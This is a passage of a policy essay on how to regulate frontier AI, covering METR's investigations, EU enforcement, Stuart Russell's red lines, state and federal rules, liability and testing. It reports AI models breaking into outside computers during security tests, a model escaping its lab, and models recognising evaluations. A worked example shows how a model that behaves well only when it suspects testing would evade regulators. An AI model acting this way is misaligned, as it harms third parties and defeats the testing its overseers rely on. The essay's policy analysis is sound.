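OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged, with unusual frankness, that it wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders in and that this influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its findings. That is an understandable compromise for an organisation that depends on invitations, but it is also a good argument for investigators who don't need one.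 The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, doesn't need an airline's permission to decide which questions to answer about a crash in the United States.

Anthropic has offered METR broader terms. Their agreement covers Anthropic's four incidents and transcripts from outside the periods of those incidents, allows employees to share confidential information, and runs for an initial eight weeks. Terms have varied in other recent work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, said that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found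 most informative, saying it could help competitors.

The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Companies may have good reasons to keep some details secret, but an independent body could keep those details confidential without letting companies choose what to investigate.

### What European officials are asking

Unlike METR, the European Commission's AI Office can compel companies to provide information. It has had enforcement powers under the AI Act since August 2026, and by mid-October it had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), says the office acted after deciding that the documents the companies had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

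Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests concerned "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". All three are things a company does, so officials can pursue them without settling whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation or which definition of alignment is correct. Companies and METR spent much of their effort on the models' reasoning, which engineers need to understand to train better models. A regulator mainly needs to know what precautions the company took and whether they were adequate given what it knew.

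The European Commission has not yet found that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission was still considering the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month. Fines could reach 3% of yearly sales.

It is also unclear whether the AI Act applies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about its scope, and some argue that an exemption for research covers tests like these. The answer matters for the OpenAI case because OpenAI had never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. If the exemption covers that model, a company could have to explain itself to European regulators over a chatbot it sells, but not over a more dangerous model that escaped from its laboratory.

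## Requiring safe AI before anyone knows how to build it, 2023 to 2026

European officials can ask OpenAI and Anthropic what precautions they took, but neither European nor American law requires a company to prove before release that its model will not break into other people's computers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has argued since 2023 that governments should require such proof. Companies reply that nobody knows how to provide it. Carmakers said much the same about the 1970 exhaust limits, then met most of them. That precedent supports Russell's case more if many of the conditions that made the emissions law succeed also hold for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

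### Russell's red lines

In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum, Russell asked that developers be required to show regulators rigorously that a system is safe before releasing it, as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power stations are. He admitted that "safe" was too vague a requirement, so he suggested starting with a few things that no AI should do, such as copying itself, getting into other computer systems or defaming real people. A developer whose system crossed one of these "red lines" would have to shut it down and withdraw it from sale. Taylor (2023), in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree*, reports that Russell also proposed a fine of 10% of annual revenue, over three times the maximum percentage that the EU's AI Act now sets for general-purpose models.

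Russell thought a system could respect every red line and still do harm. He wanted the rule partly because it would be technology-forcing, meaning that it would make companies do research on controlling AI that they would otherwise neglect.

Russell answered the companies' main objection in a July 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?* (Russell, 2024). As he described it, the companies say they cannot make confident statements about the safety of their systems, so a law requiring such statements would stop them and let China take over the world. He replied that "this is not our problem," because the companies had chosen a technology about which nobody can make such statements. He imagined an aviation industry that had given up on machines and bred enormous birds instead. When the industry asks to carry passengers, the regulator points out that in all the tests the birds have eaten the passengers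 or dropped them in the ocean. In an interview published the following month, *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1* (Bello, 2024), he compared AI companies to somebody who piles up enriched uranium with no idea how to stop it exploding.

Russell is right that a company's ignorance does not cancel its duty to protect other people, but the comparison with aircraft and medicines is imperfect. ITU's *AI Governance Day* quotes him as saying that medicines used not to be safe, and the same was true of early aircraft. Companies had been selling both for years before governments required approval, and regulators developed many of their tests along the way.

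Approval also depends on who does the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 Max but left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a write-up of a question-and-answer session, cites the crashes but wrongly says that Boeing bypassed certification. The FAA's reliance on Boeing's employees is a more useful warning for AI, where the companies also know far more than their regulators.

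### How much proof is enough?

Russell's session also covered how much risk a regulator should tolerate. According to Stellar Moments, he thought a system that impersonated a human once a month might be acceptable, but the chance of human extinction should be perhaps one in 100 million per year.

Testing can establish the first kind of limit but not the second. If a system fails with probability *p* in each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A regulator who wants to be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p* needs this chance to be under 5%, which gives

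number of tests without a failure ≈ 3/*p*

A company would need about 30,000 runs without a break-in to show that a model breaks into outside computers in fewer than one run in 10,000. That is feasible, since Anthropic's review of its own security tests covered 141,006 runs. Showing that the rate is below one in 100 million would take 300 million runs without a break-in, and nobody can run repeated trials of human extinction.

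Russell wants developers to prove safety from a system's design. One of his suggestions is a "formal oracle", an AI whose only job is to choose the next valid step in a mathematical argument. It could not deceive anyone, because everything it produced would follow from what people had put in. Another is the "assistance game", in which a machine has to serve people's interests but is uncertain what those interests are, so it has a reason to defer to people and let them switch it off. Researchers had a version working in the video game *Minecraft* by 2024. Russell admitted that they were still some way from offering the public a replacement for ChatGPT.

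The proof would also need something definite to prove. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Russell and eight other members of one of the Forum's councils proposed three tests for a good red line: the behaviour should be clearly defined and measurable, a violation should be obviously unacceptable, and the line should apply in the same way everywhere. They listed nine candidates and conceded that several fall short. For example, whether an answer counts as advice on building a biological weapon depends partly on what the person asking already knows, and countries define defamation and discrimination differently.

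Breaking into computers is one of the better candidates for a red line, but even that line needs careful drafting. Under the rule in Russell's Senate statement, Anthropic might have had to withdraw Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, which entered outside systems during security tests in 2026. A legislature could reasonably count intrusions during a poorly isolated test as violations, since the victims were real, but it would then have to make sure companies did not respond by testing less.

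### A ban, and who would benefit from it

If no company can supply the proof, a law that requires it before release bans the current generation of models. Russell seems willing to accept this. Stellar Moments quotes him as suggesting that training a "giant black box" may not be feasible, because it does not support the guarantees people need. His position is coherent, but it amounts to a choice about whether the public should have these products. A legislature that agrees with him should say so openly instead of leaving the regulator to discover that the law is a ban.

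The emissions law could also have kept products off the market, but it let companies apply for more time. Russell's red lines have no such provision. A legislature unwilling to take popular products away would probably give in at the deadline, and companies that expected this would have little reason to prepare.

Some critics worry about the effect on smaller companies. Roeland Decorte, who runs a health-technology start-up, told Taylor he feared that founders would go unheard while large companies and academics talked to governments. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) wants people to take Anthropic's warnings seriously without letting them become cover for entrenching American laboratories. Lawmakers can limit the burden on smaller companies by applying the strictest rules only above a certain size, and few start-ups can afford to train a frontier model. The danger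 of regulatory capture is greater if the largest companies help to write the tests, because they can choose ones that suit their own methods.

Foreign competition is a harder problem. Alex Younger, a former head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned at the same 2023 event that rules that made innovation too difficult would leave Britain dependent on China. But a condition on sales also applies to foreign companies. Volvo and Honda had to meet American exhaust limits to sell cars in America, and both gained from doing it well. Russell adds that China may have the strictest AI regulation in the world.

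But a model, unlike a car, can be downloaded from abroad. In *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, Schneier (2026) assumes that other frontier models are at most a few months behind the leader and open-source models less than a year behind, so a ban would only delay the problem. He thinks the delay might still be useful if countries used it to decide together what to do, but that they have no mechanism for doing so.

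### What the rules of 2026 demand

None of the main rules now in force requires the kind of proof Russell wants. The table compares what four rules require of a company.

| Rule | What a company must do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and follow it | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Manage serious risks using state-of-the-art methods | Voluntary, but based on duties in the AI Act |
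| EU rules for high-risk AI | Meet legal requirements, usually by following technical standards | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | A bill in the US Congress |

SB 53 followed the failure of a stricter bill, SB 1047. After vetoing that bill in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would disclose more, employees who raised concerns would have legal protection, and outsiders could evaluate models and report harm. Bommasani and colleagues also said that AI evaluation was not yet a rigorous science, which is a good reason to start by collecting information.

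Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. These developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A company that breaks its own plan can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

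The law makes companies more accountable without requiring them to develop new technology. A developer can no longer publish a promise and quietly ignore it, but it still decides what to promise, so a developer that promises little can fully comply. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less than they might have voluntarily.

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is separate from the one on marking AI content, goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to decide in advance which risks are acceptable, test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, and go ahead only if the results are acceptable. Each company proposes its own threshold for acceptable risk, and the EU's AI Office can challenge it.

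*From Principles to Rules* makes a good case for starting with broad principles and adding specific rules later. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that detailed rules are easier to enforce but soon go out of date and encourage box-ticking. They would require companies to follow principles under close supervision while safety practices are new and regulators know less than companies. They would also build up the regulator's expertise urgently. Without that expertise, their plan would leave companies to judge themselves. A duty to use state-of-the-art methods also has the same weakness as the 1965 exhaust law, because it requires little of companies if everyone's safeguards are poor.

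The EU's AI Act sets requirements such as accuracy and human oversight for high-risk uses of AI, including hiring and credit scoring, where a bad decision can seriously harm somebody. The European standards bodies were supposed to turn these requirements into technical standards. They did not finish in time, so lawmakers moved the main deadline from August 2026 to December 2027, and the deadline for AI inside products such as lifts from August 2027 to August 2028.

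Companies could fairly object to meeting a requirement before they had the standard for it. But unlike the EPA in 1973, the EU set no interim requirements, so its delay was closer to NHTSA's postponement of airbags. The EU could at least have required companies to publish their own test results in the meantime.

### Bills, audits and a waiting period

The American proposals of late 2026 are stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to Russell's proposal, as the only one that would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators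 inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability avoids much of the argument about feasibility, because a court can award damages for a break-in without knowing how the company should have prevented it. Russell favours liability partly because companies would need insurance, and insurers would ask for safety measures. He points to Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers set up to test electrical products after early household wiring caused fires and electrocutions.

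Liability would have been useful in the Hugging Face case, where the victim knew what had happened and the developer could afford to pay, but less useful to the two organisations that had not noticed Claude's intrusions until Anthropic contacted them. A company also cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, so liability cannot replace precautions against the worst risks.

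Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for regulation since at least July 2023. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, records him telling a Senate hearing that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release, including tests by outsiders. He also said that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" and that it was hard to find all of a system's bad behaviours without first releasing it widely, which creates the risk.

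In November 2026 Amodei set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

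Every company already knows how to comply with a waiting period. Officials would have to define "much stronger", but they could check compliance without a reliable measure of safety. Whether the delay made anybody safer would depend on what evaluators could find out in two or three months. Sacks's objection seems to fit some parts of the plan better than others. An expensive approval process could protect Anthropic from smaller rivals, but a mandatory wait after each large advance would hold back the leading companies most.

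The White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled the minimum that auditors should check. This may not matter if the standards are ready on time and the auditors report to someone other than their client.

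### Promises to stop

Companies have also set conditions for themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI later made their commitments more flexible. In its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first check that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and it would announce the change. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to hold back regardless of what its competitors did.

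Competition explains much of this. In *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Nathan Gardels quotes Russell as saying that a chief executive who stopped releases until researchers had solved the control problem would lose the investors and the company. Russell also said that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, both wanted to stop, but only if everyone else did. The judges who reviewed the exhaust limits in 1973 had a similar worry about Ford, which was ahead of GM. Companies can stop for a while, as OpenAI did when it held back its largest planned training run after the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and what would justify starting again.

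### A test the model may recognise

The emissions law worked partly because it set a measurable result and the EPA had a standard test. No such measure exists for AI as a whole, but evaluators can count violations for particular behaviours, such as unauthorised access to computers, and a law could set a maximum rate.

The difficulty is that a model may work out that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, a language model needs no special programming to recognise a test, because it can reason about its situation from what it reads.

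Suppose a model never breaks into a system when it suspects a test, but does so in 10% of other runs. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, evaluators will measure a violation rate of 0.4%. If it suspects one in only 10% of its real work, the violation rate there will be 9%. The model would meet a legal limit of 1% in testing, but its violation rate in real work would be nine times that limit.

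The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and can believe it without acting differently. Suspicion would also be less of a problem if the model were just as suspicious during ordinary work, because it would not separate tests from real use. Suspicion can also make a model look more dangerous in a test than it would be elsewhere. In the incidents of 2026, Mythos 5 did harmful things while writing that its surroundings were simulated. Whether a test understates or overstates the danger, the regulator cannot assume that the measured rate matches the rate in real use.

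For cars, the remedy was to add measurements on the road. The equivalent for AI is to monitor real use, build tests from records of real tasks, and require companies to report incidents. Most of that evidence arrives only after release, so approval before release, the strictest proposal, relies most on the tests that are hardest to trust. A regulator could reduce this problem by approving a limited release and extending it only after checking how the model behaved. Ruckelshaus took a similar approach when he required catalytic converters in California first.

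### The other conditions

Carmakers also had a plausible method to develop, the oxidation catalyst. AI companies have methods for reducing intrusions. They can isolate test environments, restrict agents' access and monitor their actions, and the improvement in newer Claude models suggests that training can make harmful actions rarer. Companies could extend these methods to comply with a law that required fewer intrusions, but they would have to invent a new one if the law required proof of zero intrusions.

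Russell hopes that the second kind of law would push companies towards designs that people can understand. A tight deadline might have the opposite effect. Carmakers facing one kept their old engines and added catalytic converters, and AI companies would probably keep their current models and add more filters and monitors. Russell criticizes this approach as trying to make AI safe instead of making safe AI.

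Engelhard and Volvo stood to make money by showing that the carmakers were wrong. Few companies in AI are in that position. A developer can advertise a safer model, but customers cannot easily check the claim, and no law yet gives safer models a sales advantage. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes creating that advantage through rewards, including tax credits for safety research, preference in government contracts and public prizes. He cites the 1983 Orphan Drug Act, which used tax credits to encourage drug companies to work on rare diseases. He thinks AI safety research needs similar encouragement, and says that OpenAI gave its Superalignment team only 1% to 2% of its computing power after promising 20%.

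Arbel's rewards could help supply the missing method, though he acknowledges that AI does not yet have an equivalent of the three-point seat belt. Companies might also claim the credits for ordinary product development, since many safety benchmarks mostly track how capable a model is. The history of car safety suggests that rewards alone are not enough. Volvo made the three-point belt standard in 1959 and let other companies use the design, but the belt took decades to become the norm everywhere.

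The EPA could use subpoenas and compare results from rival companies. The EU's AI Office has comparable legal powers, though lawyers disagree about whether those powers cover research models. American officials still depend largely on what companies agree to show them. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would change that. But access solves less of the problem for AI than it did for cars. An EPA engineer could measure a car's exhaust, but Schneier points out that nobody has a technical means of verifying the integrity of an AI system.

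Carmakers that wanted more time had to justify the request in public and meet interim limits. None of the postponements or plans of 2026 includes both requirements. The EU delayed its high-risk rules for everyone, including companies that were ready. Amodei's waiting period at least makes the developer wait instead of delaying the rule.

The remaining condition was that the government could require others to help where needed, as it did when it made oil companies supply unleaded petrol. In AI, one company often trains a general model and another adapts it for a hospital or a bank. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model of this arrangement to show why regulating only the second company can make products less safe.

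In a simple version, the maker adds some safety to the model, and the adapter can then add more. Suppose each unit of safety in the final product brings in revenue of 2, which the companies share equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

| Minimum safety required by law | Added by the maker | Final product | Maker's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
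| 0.9 from the adapter only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 from the maker and 1.2 in the final product | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With a minimum of 0.9 for the adapter alone, the maker can stop spending on safety, because the law forces the adapter to make up the difference. The final product is less safe than it would be with no law, and the adapter earns almost nothing. With suitable minimums for both, the product is safer and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. Laufer and colleagues assume that a regulator can measure safety and punish every violation, so their model cannot be used to work out the right minimums for real AI. But it is a good argument against exempting the companies that train frontier models and leaving the duties to their customers.

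Russell would extend the duties to chipmakers. Under his proposal, computers would run only software that came with a mathematical proof of safety, which the hardware would check. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so this might be easier to enforce than a rule about software, which is easy to copy. The proposal would not help until somebody could produce such proofs for a frontier model. A chip can check a proof without any central authority, but people would still have to agree on what the proof must show.
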